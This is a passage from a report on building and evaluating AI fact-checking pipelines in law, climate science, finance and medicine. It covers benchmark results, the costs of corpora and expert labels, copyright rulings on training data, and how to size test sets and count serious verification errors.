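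Newer models have had trouble identifying overruled cases even when given the opinion that overruled them. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later one explicitly overruled the earlier. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion and asked what it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 per cent correctly and GPT-5 71 per cent. When asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 was right 75 per cent of the time and wrongly answered "no" in 55 cases. Half the opinions were longer than 17,600 words, so length may have caused some of the failures. GPT-5 also did worse on older opinions, identifying the overruled case in only 35 per cent of those before 1882, compared with 82 per cent of those since 1954. Both models date from 2025, and current ones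 may do better.

### Checking what a case says

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report in *Who Checks the Citations?* that lawyers and people representing themselves have filed more than 1,000 court documents with invented citations. They sorted citation errors into five types: the case doesn't exist, its name and reference belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation is altered, or the case doesn't support the point. They built a test set of 1,300 items by planting such errors in excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022 and adding language models' summaries of rulings.

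Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent that could search a case database and the web, had the best F1 score, at 68.8 per cent. It found 63 per cent of the errors, and 76 per cent of the errors it flagged were real. GPT-5, running in a different agent, found 84 per cent of the errors, but only 41 per cent of those it flagged were real. A court clerk might still prefer GPT-5, because missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary check, while a busy law firm might not.

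GPT-5 caught 95 per cent of the altered quotations but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. For many cases, only commercial databases have the official page numbers. CourtListener, the free database used in the test, also lacked 132 of the correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 66 per cent of these as false, and GPT-5 reported 25 per cent. When a system can't find a case in an incomplete database, it should return an NEI verdict or search again.

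This benchmark's five error types do not include citing an overruled case, so a checker could get a perfect score and still approve a genuine, accurately quoted ruling that is no longer law.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models notice that a court did not say something. Its dataset, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote the claims, and each is supported by the decision, refuted by it or not found in it. The "not found" claims add something plausible, such as a precedent the court never cited or an argument it never discussed. The seven models received the whole decision each time, so they did not have to search for evidence.

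Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 97 per cent of the labels right, though Demir and Canbaz had also used it in preparing the dataset. Overall, the seven models labelled 15.4 per cent of the "not found" claims as "supported", compared with 4.3 per cent of the refuted ones. Much of that gap is due to one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled nearly half of the "not found" claims as "supported". Without it the figure is about 10 per cent, still more than twice the rate for refuted claims. The models also had some trouble with claims that credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, and caught 86 per cent of them on average.

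Some of the accepted claims were true. One said an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of an accident that injured someone. The decision named only a section of the traffic law, but that section covers exactly this offence. Demir and Canbaz count the verdict "supported" as an error because the decision doesn't include that description, though a practising lawyer would probably accept the claim.

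### Judging answers by legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter test of legal answers that would also give a more sensible result in the traffic case. They argue that evaluators should check whether each important claim has *warrant*, which means that its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation and jurisdiction, is in force on the relevant date, and has the authority the answer attributes to it.

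Their main example is a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The federal rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, but its previous paragraph sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. An answer that cites the 30-day paragraph would pass a check that the source exists and is relevant, and an ordinary verifier given only that paragraph would have no basis for rejecting the answer.

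The scheme also splits NEI into three labels. "No address" means the source covers the topic but doesn't address the claim. "Out of scope" means the source doesn't apply, for instance because it comes from another jurisdiction. "Unsettled" means valid sources conflict or none settles the question. A lawyer would search again after the first two and warn the client after the third. Another label, "inferential support", covers claims that follow from a source through a definition or cross-reference. It would probably fit the traffic case.

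Lawyers may disagree too much for such labels to be reliable. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that the labels should record the disagreement, and that a system should get credit for pointing it out. The proposal has little evidence so far. Their pilot consists of 18 answers they wrote themselves to show that a citation can pass simpler checks and fail this one. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed how real systems are assessed, and nobody has yet tested this at scale.

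### Climate science: how sure the experts are

Climate science has an unusually clear top authority, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It reviews the whole literature every several years and gives its main findings a confidence level, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where the panel can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent.

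A verifier has to treat these terms as part of the finding. The panel's 2021 report expresses low confidence in long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur. The claim that hurricanes have become more frequent over the past century should therefore be labelled NEI, although a verifier could mistake "low confidence" for a refutation. The report also finds it likely that major storms have made up a growing share of all tropical cyclones over four decades. That claim can fairly be labelled "Supported", but the user should also learn that the panel allows up to one chance in three that it is wrong.

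When the Supreme Court overrules a precedent, the new ruling replaces the old one at once. A new climate paper, by contrast, is one more piece of evidence, and the last full assessment may still be the better guide. But assessments also go out of date. The 2021 volume on physical science covered papers accepted by January of that year, and it revised a central estimate, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel's "likely" range was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius in 2013, and it narrowed this to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021. A corpus with both reports would contain an authoritative passage for each range, and only the date would show which is current.

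Evidence can also conflict, which a three-label scheme can't show. In their climate dataset, Diggelmann and colleagues added a fourth label, "disputed", for claims with at least one supporting and one refuting sentence among the five retrieved from Wikipedia. About a tenth of the claims have this label. It is useful, but it marks a conflict between sentences, which may not reflect any conflict among scientists. One sentence might describe the Arctic and the other Antarctica, or one might quote a politician. To decide whether the science is disputed, a system would have to account for where each sentence came from and how much weight it deserves.

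### Finance: the right number in the wrong account

Many financial claims are about a number, and a company's own filing normally settles them. Arithmetic is a small part of the difficulty. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the causes of 190 wrong answers by AI systems that analyse company reports. The model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 32 to a wrong definition or method, but only two to arithmetic or accounting errors. No human checked these classifications. In one case, a system was asked what share of Caterpillar's business one division made up. It divided by the company's total revenue and got 19.1 per cent, but it should have divided by the revenue of all the reported divisions, which gives 17.5 per cent.

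Zhu, White and colleagues measured such errors directly in *NumTrace*, a benchmark from October 2026. They wrote 540 questions about 2,163 documents, mostly filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. They then tested three current models and checked each number in the answers in two main ways. The value check tests whether the digits match the cited source. The binding check tests whether the number belongs to the company, item, period, unit and scope stated in the answer.

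| Share of numbers that passed | Value check | Binding check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% |

Asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A verifier that only looked for the number in the cited document would have approved the answer. On questions about groups, about 91 per cent of the numbers passed the value check but fewer than half passed the binding check, though the questions covered only nine groups.

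Between 68 and 82 per cent of the numbers that failed a check were correct copies or sums attached to the wrong thing. The way Zhu and colleagues defined the checks raises this share, because an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand still passes the value check. The automatic scoring also had faults, and fixing them raised Claude's score on the binding check from 71 to 94 per cent without any change in Claude's answers.

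Units and corrections in finance follow rules that a reader can't always see in the document. Investment managers reported their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that, so the same number can represent amounts that differ by a factor of a thousand. Some amendments replace the earlier list of holdings, while others add to it. When an amendment adds to the list, a pipeline that always preferred the latest document would miss holdings listed only in the earlier one. It would also misjudge a claim about what investors could have known in March if it relied on a correction published in June.

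The label "not enough information" (NEI) needs care as well. A company may leave a column out of its table on executives' deferred pay if it has nothing to report, so a missing column can answer the question. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate "not reported" from "not found by rule", which means that their program found no value but the company may still have disclosed one. *FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, labels both "unverifiable".

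### How much of this can go into metadata and code

One could argue that none of this requires a new verifier. The existing verifier could keep comparing claims with passages, while the corpus records each document's date, jurisdiction, status and quality rating, and ordinary code applies the field's rules. Forcha and colleagues did a little of this for traffic law by limiting each search to the relevant state.

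FinVerify is the most complete attempt. A language model picks out the figures behind an answer, with a quotation, period and unit for each, and code discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence. Other code then checks whether the sources were public at the relevant date, whether the figures come from those sources and are comparable, and whether the calculation and definition are right. Where possible, FinVerify recomputes the answer from filed data, as does *VeriFin* (2026). It accepts an answer only if every applicable check succeeds, rejects it if a check proves an error, and otherwise abstains.

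Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model that simply judged each answer. The first column below, calculated from their figures, shows the result of accepting every answer without checking. FinVerify's scores leave out the answers it abstained on, which were probably harder than average.

| Correct decisions | Accept everything | Model as judge | FinVerify | FinVerify abstained on |
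|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling: totals from company accounts | 84% | 58% | 97% | 4 answers |
| FinanceBench-67: questions on filings | 67% | 52% | 80% | 17 answers |
| Agent Finance Reasoning: long analyses | 47% | 63% | 70% | 67 answers |
| FinQA: one passage and table | 84% | 38% | 82% | 83 answers |
| TAT-QA: one passage and table | 91% | 41% | 90% | 39 answers |

The rules worked very well on XBRLFiling, where companies had filed both the figures and the formulas that connect them. The comparison with the judge exaggerates the rules' advantage, because FinVerify had access to the full filings and the judge didn't. Nearly all the judge's mistakes there came from rejecting correct answers, and it could not abstain when its evidence was incomplete. On FinQA and TAT-QA, which provide no filed data, FinVerify made about as many correct decisions as it would have by accepting every answer.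 On the long analyses it approved only 21 of the 190 wrong answers, but also only 69 of the 167 right ones. Rules in code are therefore most useful in fields that already publish their facts as data, and a bank's internal memos are more like FinQA than XBRLFiling.

Law has some of the necessary data. Jurisdiction, court and date are easy to record. Commercial services also mark cases that later courts have overruled, but Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener lacks this information. Even with complete marks, some rulings would be hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues included only rulings that the Supreme Court had explicitly overruled, and left out those it had limited or distinguished (found inapplicable to different facts). A court may also overrule one point in a case and leave the others standing, so code that rejected the whole case would reject claims that are still good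 law.

In medicine, a builder can copy a published GRADE rating into the corpus, but producing a new one takes judgement. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing clinical guidelines, two AI agents work on the GRADE ratings in parallel, and experts decide when the agents disagree. The experts may also disagree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had physicians grade a model's answers to clinical cases. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 on whether an answer had found the right evidence, and from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it had applied the evidence properly. These figures are rough because few answers met the criteria for finding the right evidence, but they suggest that doctors differ most on how to apply evidence, which is also the hardest step to write as a rule.

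In finance, *FinVerBench* (2026), a set of tests built from tagged company accounts, started with 50 companies but had to drop seven, mainly financial holding companies whose filings used non-standard tags or lacked important items. A bank checking claims about other banks could run into the same problem.

Someone also has to choose the rules that determine the correct answers, and Zhu and colleagues needed 216 of them for their benchmark. An independent programmer who worked only from the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled values, so the rules are precise enough to implement in code. But only 22 follow an outside authority such as the SEC's instructions. The other 194 are the team's own choices, and different reasonable choices would change some of the answers. For ExxonMobil, for example, they counted current debt as 4,955 and marked Claude wrong for giving 4,892,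 the company's figure for long-term debt due within a year. A compliance department that uses such a checker is accepting its developers' definitions, so it should read them before relying on the results.

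## What a specialised corpus costs to build, license and maintain

People's time is usually the largest cost of a specialised corpus. Computing costs very little, at least when a system checks each claim with a single call to a model, and the texts may be free or cost whatever the publisher charges. A budget should therefore list access to texts, expert labels, computing and upkeep separately. A cheaper method often removes only one of these costs. For example, a bank that uses a general model to avoid paying for labels still has to pay someone to remove outdated rules from the corpus.

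### Which texts are free

Medicine and finance have the best free collections. In law, the judgments are mostly public, but convenient access to them often isn't.

| Source | Terms |
|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | Free to download in bulk, though publishers may own the copyright in individual abstracts |
| PubMed Central, a related archive of full papers | Free to read, but only part of it allows bulk copying, and some of those licences exclude commercial use |
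| UMLS | Free licence, with extra conditions on some of the vocabularies |
| Clinical references such as UpToDate | Subscription, which doesn't normally include the right to copy the text into another system |
| US federal court records | The official system, PACER, charges by the page; CourtListener is free but incomplete |
| Commercial legal databases | Subscription, or up to $100 for one search |
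| US company filings | Free from the SEC, including the tagged figures |
| IPCC assessment reports | Free to download, though the panel keeps the copyright |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies sell most of them, including many that the law requires people to follow |

The American court prices come from Liu and colleagues, who argue that access to information limits legal fact-checking however good the model is. About a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

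Law doesn't have to work this way. Canada's federation of law societies maintains CanLII, a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts that is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but no American court could reasonably assume that checking is this easy.

Journal publishers have begun to sell AI companies access to their content, at prices suited to very large buyers. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to Informa's content. The deal is a poor guide to what a law firm would pay for a few journals, but it shows that publishers now treat machine use as a separate product.

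Even free texts have to be assembled into a corpus. Cho and Lee (2025), in *K-COMP*, point out that researchers on general subjects can all search Wikipedia, while specialised fields have no agreed corpus. For medical questions they used MedCorp, which combines Wikipedia, PubMed, textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, filtered 1.1 terabytes of publicly accessible Chinese and English text down to 5.25 million medical documents. They needed the text to train a model, so their collection is far larger than most fact-checkers need, but a search corpus requires the same kind of selection.

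### What copyright allows

Developers can train a legal retriever on publishers' summaries of judgments (headnotes). Ross Intelligence, a small legal search engine company, did almost exactly this, and the headnotes' publisher sued it.

Ross wanted its search engine to answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. It had about ten million opinions, which anyone may copy, but it needed examples of good and bad search results to train the engine. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross first tried to license material from Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from another company. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's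 headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not *fair use*, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to replace Westlaw. The ruling concerns 2,243 headnotes. For these, the trial judge had found the memo's question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

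Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force, because Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinion and keep each headnote short. But the 2,243 headnotes differed noticeably from the opinions, so there were at least two ways to state each point.

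The case may not be over. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had "asked the wrong question" throughout. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December and that Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court takes only a small share of the cases it is asked to hear. Ross shut down in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued, so a small company can lose its business long before the law is settled.

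It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists three ways the case differs from the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system didn't generate text, the headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with their owner. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed the first difference, but that lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in pending cases almost immediately.

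Unlike Ross, a bank that builds a checker for its own staff doesn't compete with a publisher. But the trial judge also counted harm to the possible market for licensing data to AI developers, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. An owner could make that argument against almost any builder. The judge counted it in Ross's favour that it never showed the headnotes to its users. A fact-checker would lose that advantage if it displayed a copyrighted passage beside each verdict, but letting people see the evidence is much of the purpose of grounding.

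The safest course in the United States is to work from the opinions themselves. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have done so, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross would then have had to pay people to write questions without the headnotes' help, so the copying saved it labelling costs as well as licence fees. In the European Union, anyone may copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and research organisations may do so for scientific research even if the owner has.

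Five months before the Ross decision, the same court took a more generous view of copying the law. UpCodes, a commercial website, publishes building codes and the technical standards they incorporate. ASTM, a standards body, sued over ten standards that it sells. The court found that UpCodes' fair use defence will probably succeed, because the site makes binding law freely accessible and can't do that without copying the text, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes Inc* notes that another federal appeals court had earlier protected a non-profit group that posts such standards.

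This is of limited help to a builder who wants to check claims about building regulations. The ruling is preliminary, and the court said it lacked information about ASTM's losses. The law firm Reed Smith warns that publishing standards with legal force is a narrow case and that the ruling doesn't give general permission to train AI. It also doesn't cover standards that no law has adopted, which an engineering firm may need just as much.

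### What expert labels cost

Teams seldom publish what they paid their experts, but there is an estimate for CUAD, a 2021 dataset of commercial contracts labelled by law students and lawyers. Its builders valued it at over $2 million, assuming that people reviewed each of its 9,283 pages at least four times, at five to ten minutes a page and $500 an hour. That is closer to what a client would pay for the work than to what the project spent. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost between $310,000 and $620,000.

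A verifier may need far fewer labels. If an expert takes ten minutes to read a claim with its evidence and choose a label, and costs $100 an hour, labelling the 1,008 examples that Kumar used to train each of his small models would take 168 hours and cost $16,800. Ross's memos contained at least 100,000 labelled passages, which would have cost about $1.7 million on the same assumptions. The ten minutes and the hourly cost are both assumed, and a lawyer reading a long judgment would need more time.

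One label per claim may not be enough, because experts disagree. The disagreement rate was 22 per cent in the cancer study by Reisle and colleagues. At that rate, having two experts label every claim and a third settle the disagreements would raise the cost of labelling 1,008 claims from $16,800 to about $37,300. Clearer instructions might reduce the disagreement, particularly about the NEI label, but someone would have to write and test them.

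More labels can improve a verifier considerably. When Kumar increased the HealthVer training examples for BioLinkBERT from 1,008 to 10,590, the model's macro-F1 rose from 62.4 to 81.9. At the assumed rate, the additional labels would cost about $160,000, or $8,200 per point gained. HealthVer is free for medical teams to download, but a team in tax law would have to pay for a similar dataset.

### When a small trained model pays for itself

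Kumar's price table, from early 2026, puts 1,000 checks at $1.30 with GPT-4o, $0.575 with GPT-5 and $0.0292 with a small model on a rented graphics processor (GPU). Tuning the small model costs $0.35 once. The number of checks at which it becomes cheaper is

break-even = (cost of labels + cost of tuning) / (general model's price per check − small model's price per check)

The small model costs $1.2708 less than GPT-4o per 1,000 checks, so if the labels are free, it recovers its $0.35 upfront cost after about 275 checks. Kumar calls small tuned models "strictly preferable" on performance and cost. The claim about cost is nearly right for someone with a free dataset, but having to pay for labels changes the result completely.

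| Labels (ten minutes each, $100 an hour) | Initial cost | Break-even against GPT-4o | Break-even against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.35 | 275 checks | 641 checks |
| 150, one expert each | $2,500 | 2.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1,008, one expert each | $16,800 | 13.2 million | 30.8 million |
| 1,008, two experts and a third for disagreements | $37,300 | 29.3 million | 68.3 million |

A compliance department that checks 1,000 claims a day would take 36 years to reach the break-even point of 13.2 million, while a commercial service that checks 100,000 a day would take about four and a half months. For most firms, then, saving on computing is a bad reason to pay for labels, and a worse one as general models get cheaper. GPT-5 already costs less than half as much as GPT-4o in Kumar's table, which alone more than doubles the break-even point. A builder should put current prices into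 the formula before deciding.

The small model's price is also uncertain. Kumar gives the same $0.0292 for BioLinkBERT as for Mistral-7B, a model many times its size, so the figure is probably a flat estimate rather than a measurement of each model. It also seems to assume that the GPU is always busy. At $0.35 an hour, which fits Kumar's tuning cost, running a GPU all year costs about $3,070, enough to buy 2.4 million GPT-4o checks, or roughly 6,500 a day. A firm with fewer checks than that should run them in batches and switch the GPU off between batches.

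Longer evidence, by contrast, lowers the number of checks needed to break even. If a pipeline sends ten times as much text as Kumar's short prompts and both prices rise in proportion, that number falls to 1.3 million with 1,008 paid labels.

Agents, which run several searches before they answer, cost even more. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps for each excerpt from a legal brief, although half the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It repeated a failed citation lookup in 40 per cent of the runs. A small model may not be a usable substitute, because Qwen3-8B, without special training, found fewer than half as many of the planted errors as GPT-5 in the same set-up. But one $100 search of a commercial legal database costs as much as 77,000 of Kumar's GPT-4o checks, so a legal team should negotiate its database contract before it tries to cut the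 cost of the model.

The break-even calculation also assumes that both models are equally accurate. That is reasonable for SciFact, but on HealthVer the tuned Mistral labelled 66 per cent of claims correctly and GPT-4o 56 per cent. If each wrong verdict wastes a dollar of somebody's time, ten fewer errors save $10 per 100 checks, far more than the saving on computing, and $16,800 of labels would pay for themselves after about 166,000 checks. Accuracy is therefore the better reason to buy labels. However, adding worked examples to the prompt or using a newer general model might close the gap at a much lower cost.

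### Keeping the corpus up to date

Re-indexing is usually cheap. Changing the embedding model means computing a new vector for every passage. For 20 million abstracts of about 300 tokens each, this would cost about $120 at two cents per million tokens, a price some providers have charged for small models. Storing and searching the vectors costs extra, but computing still costs much less than paying people to decide what belongs in the index.

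That decision is easiest in medicine. PubMed issues daily updates, and the Retraction Watch database, which lists retractions across all fields, has been free since 2023, so a program can remove most retracted papers without anyone reading them. Guidelines take more work, because a new edition may change one recommendation and leave the rest alone. In law, the commercial services that mark overruled cases, such as Westlaw's KeyCite, require a subscription. A builder who relied on free judgments would have to read new rulings for their effect on old ones, which is skilled and ongoing work.

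Maintaining a corpus of standards means keeping old versions as well as adding new ones. By the time of the ruling in the UpCodes case, ASTM had updated nine of the ten disputed standards, but the 2018 building code still incorporated the earlier versions. A system needs the old text to check whether a building complies with that code, and the new text, which may still be behind a paywall, to check a claim about current industry practice. The corpus also has to record each version's date and where it applies.

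A small corpus needs less of this work. If a clinician spent five minutes twice a year on each of the 280 passages in Forcha and colleagues' allergy corpus, at $100 an hour, upkeep would cost about $4,700 a year. After four years the firm would have spent more on upkeep than on 1,008 labels. These figures are invented and the corpus is tiny, but they suggest upkeep belongs in the first budget.

Training data goes out of date too. A label of "supported" may become wrong when a court overrules the case behind it, and a verifier trained on old labels may then need new labels. A general model avoids the expense of relabelling, but its owner may change or withdraw it, and the firm must then pay to repeat its tests.

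### Cheaper routes and what they leave unpaid

| Route | Cost it mainly avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written by a general model | Most of the expert time | Access, upkeep and experts to check a sample |
| A few hundred expert labels added to a free general dataset | Most of the expert time | Access and upkeep |
| A small closed corpus of public documents | Licences and much of the upkeep | Claims that the corpus doesn't cover |
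| Search over the open web | Building and maintaining a corpus | Unreliable sources, and a fee for each search |

Machine-made labels save the most money. At Kumar's price, GPT-4o could label 1,008 examples for $1.31. Using a panel of three models, as the Med-V1 team did, would still cost only a few dollars. If an expert checked 100 of the labels, the total would be about $1,700, a tenth of the cost of labelling everything by hand. The small model would then break even against GPT-4o after about 1.3 million checks. But machine-made labels can be wrong a fifth of the time or more, as earlier experiments found. Some model providers also forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models, so a builder would need to check the terms first.

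Adding a few expert labels to a general dataset is more cautious, but the gains from about 150 examples varied widely between datasets. A team could label 150 claims for $2,500 and then decide whether to pay for more.

A small closed corpus works best where the user can limit the subject, as in a clinic that checks only statements about allergies. Its weakness is that it can't settle many claims. Users may accept "not covered" more readily from a tool for one clinic than from one advertised as covering all of medicine.

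A fact-checking system can search the open web instead of using a specialised corpus, but then the model, rather than the builder, has to assess whether each source is authoritative and current, and it has to do so during every check. Copyright still applies to the pages, and paywalls hide many of the best legal and clinical sources from an ordinary search.

Builders can also shorten the evidence before the main model reads it. Cho and Lee trained a two-billion-parameter model to condense five medical passages and add short definitions of the terms in the question. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training summaries, so experts didn't have to write them. On one set of medical questions, Llama 3 8B's factual consistency score rose from 52 with the full passages to 64 with the condensed text. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored one or two points lower with the condensed text on all three sets. These tests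 measured question answering, not fact-checking, and a summary could easily omit the date or exception that determines whether a claim is true. Since computing is normally the smallest cost, a firm that already uses a strong model has little reason to take that risk.

### Where no usable corpus exists

Arbitration rulings, private contracts and banks' internal policies are mostly confidential, so each organisation can build a corpus for itself but no one can build one for the whole field. Engineering standards are well organised, but anyone building a corpus must pay for those that no law has adopted. American legal documents are public, yet gaps still affect people without money most. Liu and colleagues point out that people who represent themselves in court are the most likely to draft with AI and the least likely to have a commercial database to check the result.

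Language is a separate obstacle, because English medical text is more plentiful and often better than text in other languages. Chen and colleagues tried to get round this by having ChatGPT turn each of their documents, whether English or Chinese, into a question and answer in Chinese. The larger of the two models they trained on this material averaged 52 per cent across the two tracks of China's 2023 pharmacist licensing exam, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4.

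GPT-4 scored 57 per cent on the general pharmacy track and 39 per cent on the traditional Chinese medicine track, while the specialised model scored 53 and 52 per cent. The difference between the tracks matters for other fields. GPT-4 was trained mostly on English text and could apply much of its knowledge of ordinary drugs in Chinese, but its training data apparently included too little about traditional Chinese medicine, which people write about mainly in Chinese.

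Chen and colleagues believe that their method would work equally well in finance, law and other languages. That seems optimistic for law. Statins work the same way in Portugal as in the United States, so someone building a fact-checking system in Portugal can translate a claim about statins and search PubMed. Checking a claim about Portuguese tenancy law requires Portuguese statutes and judgments, which translated American cases can't replace.

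## How to test and introduce a pipeline in a new field

A pipeline's scores in medicine don't reliably predict how it will do in another field, so a builder has to test it on claims that practitioners in the new field have labelled. Estimating accuracy takes about 250 such claims, but showing that the worst errors are rare and setting the abstention threshold each take more.

Suppose a law firm in Ireland has a medical checker with a PubMed corpus, a general model as verifier and the usual three labels. The firm wants to use it on statements about employment law.

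### Which users, which sources, which labels

The firm should first write down who will use the checker and on what text. If solicitors will run it on draft letters of advice, for example, the claims will be full sentences in legal prose, and a solicitor who gets no verdict can look up the rule. If the firm later put the checker on its website for employees, it would have to test it again, because the claims would sound more like "my boss can't sack me while I'm off sick" and no lawyer would see the verdict first.

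Next, practitioners list the sources that count, rank them and note when each one expires. Irish sick pay shows why the firm can't leave this to the retriever. As passed, the Sick Leave Act 2022 gave employees three paid days a year. A ministerial order raised this to five from January 2024. The government also announced a rise to seven days in 2025 but later dropped the plan. All three documents are official, and each supports a different answer for 2025. The firm's rules should put a later order above the original text of an Act, exclude announcements and attach dates to every provision.

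The labels need the same attention. An Irish employee normally needs a year's service to claim unfair dismissal, but not if the employer dismissed her for being pregnant. If a letter states the rule without the exception, the solicitors have to decide whether the claim is "supported". They might add a label for rules with exceptions, and split "not enough information" into "the corpus doesn't cover this" and "the law is unsettled". Every extra label needs its own test claims, so it is sensible to add one only if it would change what a solicitor does.

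### How many claims to test

The test claims should come from real letters, since claims written by a system's developers may leave out the kinds of claim it handles badly. Forcha and colleagues wrote their own, but they took one precaution worth copying. Before the final tuning, they froze most of their legal test claims and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, so that any later change could be detected.

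The solicitors who label the claims should use the whole law library, not only the checker's corpus. Otherwise the test will contain only claims that the corpus can settle. The firm should also take just one claim from each letter, since ten claims about the same dismissal are likely to succeed or fail together. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which tests ways of checking a model's reasoning, similarly uses one solution per problem.

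The number of claims needed to estimate accuracy is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected accuracy, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the constant for 95 per cent confidence. For an accuracy of about 80 per cent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 claims. Forcha and colleagues had 141 legal claims, so their accuracy of 80 per cent could really be anything from about 74 to 87.

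A random sample of solicitors' letters will contain few false claims. If a tenth are false, a sample of 246 claims will include about 25 false ones, and the firm could estimate the share of them that the checker catches to within only about 16 percentage points. It should collect more false claims, for instance from drafts that a partner has corrected, and report the results on them separately.

### Counting serious errors separately

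A serious error is a verdict that calls a true claim false or a false claim true. An accuracy score includes a serious error and an abstention alike as one wrong answer, although a serious error can do more harm. For example, an Irish employee generally has six months to bring a complaint of unfair dismissal. If the checker abstains on that claim, a solicitor spends a few minutes looking it up, but if it endorses a letter that gives the limit as twelve months, the client may lose the case.

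Choosing a system by accuracy alone can therefore increase the harm. Forcha and colleagues found this when they varied their traffic-law checker.

| Version | Accuracy | Serious errors in 141 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Small verifier, five retrieved rules | 80.1% | 5 |
| Small verifier, ten retrieved rules | 85.1% | 10 |
| Verifier twice the size, five retrieved rules | 83.0% | 13 |

The two more accurate versions gave more verdicts and made a larger number of serious errors. The larger verifier, for example, rejected the true claim that Florida's drink-driving limit is 0.08. The test used so few claims that the differences could be due to chance. But Forcha and colleagues had decided beforehand to choose the version with the fewest serious errors and to use accuracy only to break ties. The firm could adopt the same rule.

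The firm needs a larger test to show that serious errors are rare. If it checks about 300 verdicts and finds no serious errors, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. This is because, at a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 299 verdicts is just under 5 per cent (0.99²⁹⁹). If the test finds even one serious error, the firm needs considerably more verdicts to make the same claim.

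| Errors found | Verdicts needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are numbers of verdicts, not claims. A checker that abstains on everything makes no serious errors, so abstentions can't count as evidence of safety. The five errors that Forcha and colleagues found were 3.5 per cent of all claims but 4.9 per cent of those on which their system gave a verdict.

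### Three runs to find the fault

The firm should run the test set through the same verifier three times: with the claim alone, with the passages the retriever finds, and with gold evidence the solicitors have chosen. For NEI claims, the gold evidence should be relevant passages that neither prove nor disprove the claim, since an empty field would reveal the answer.

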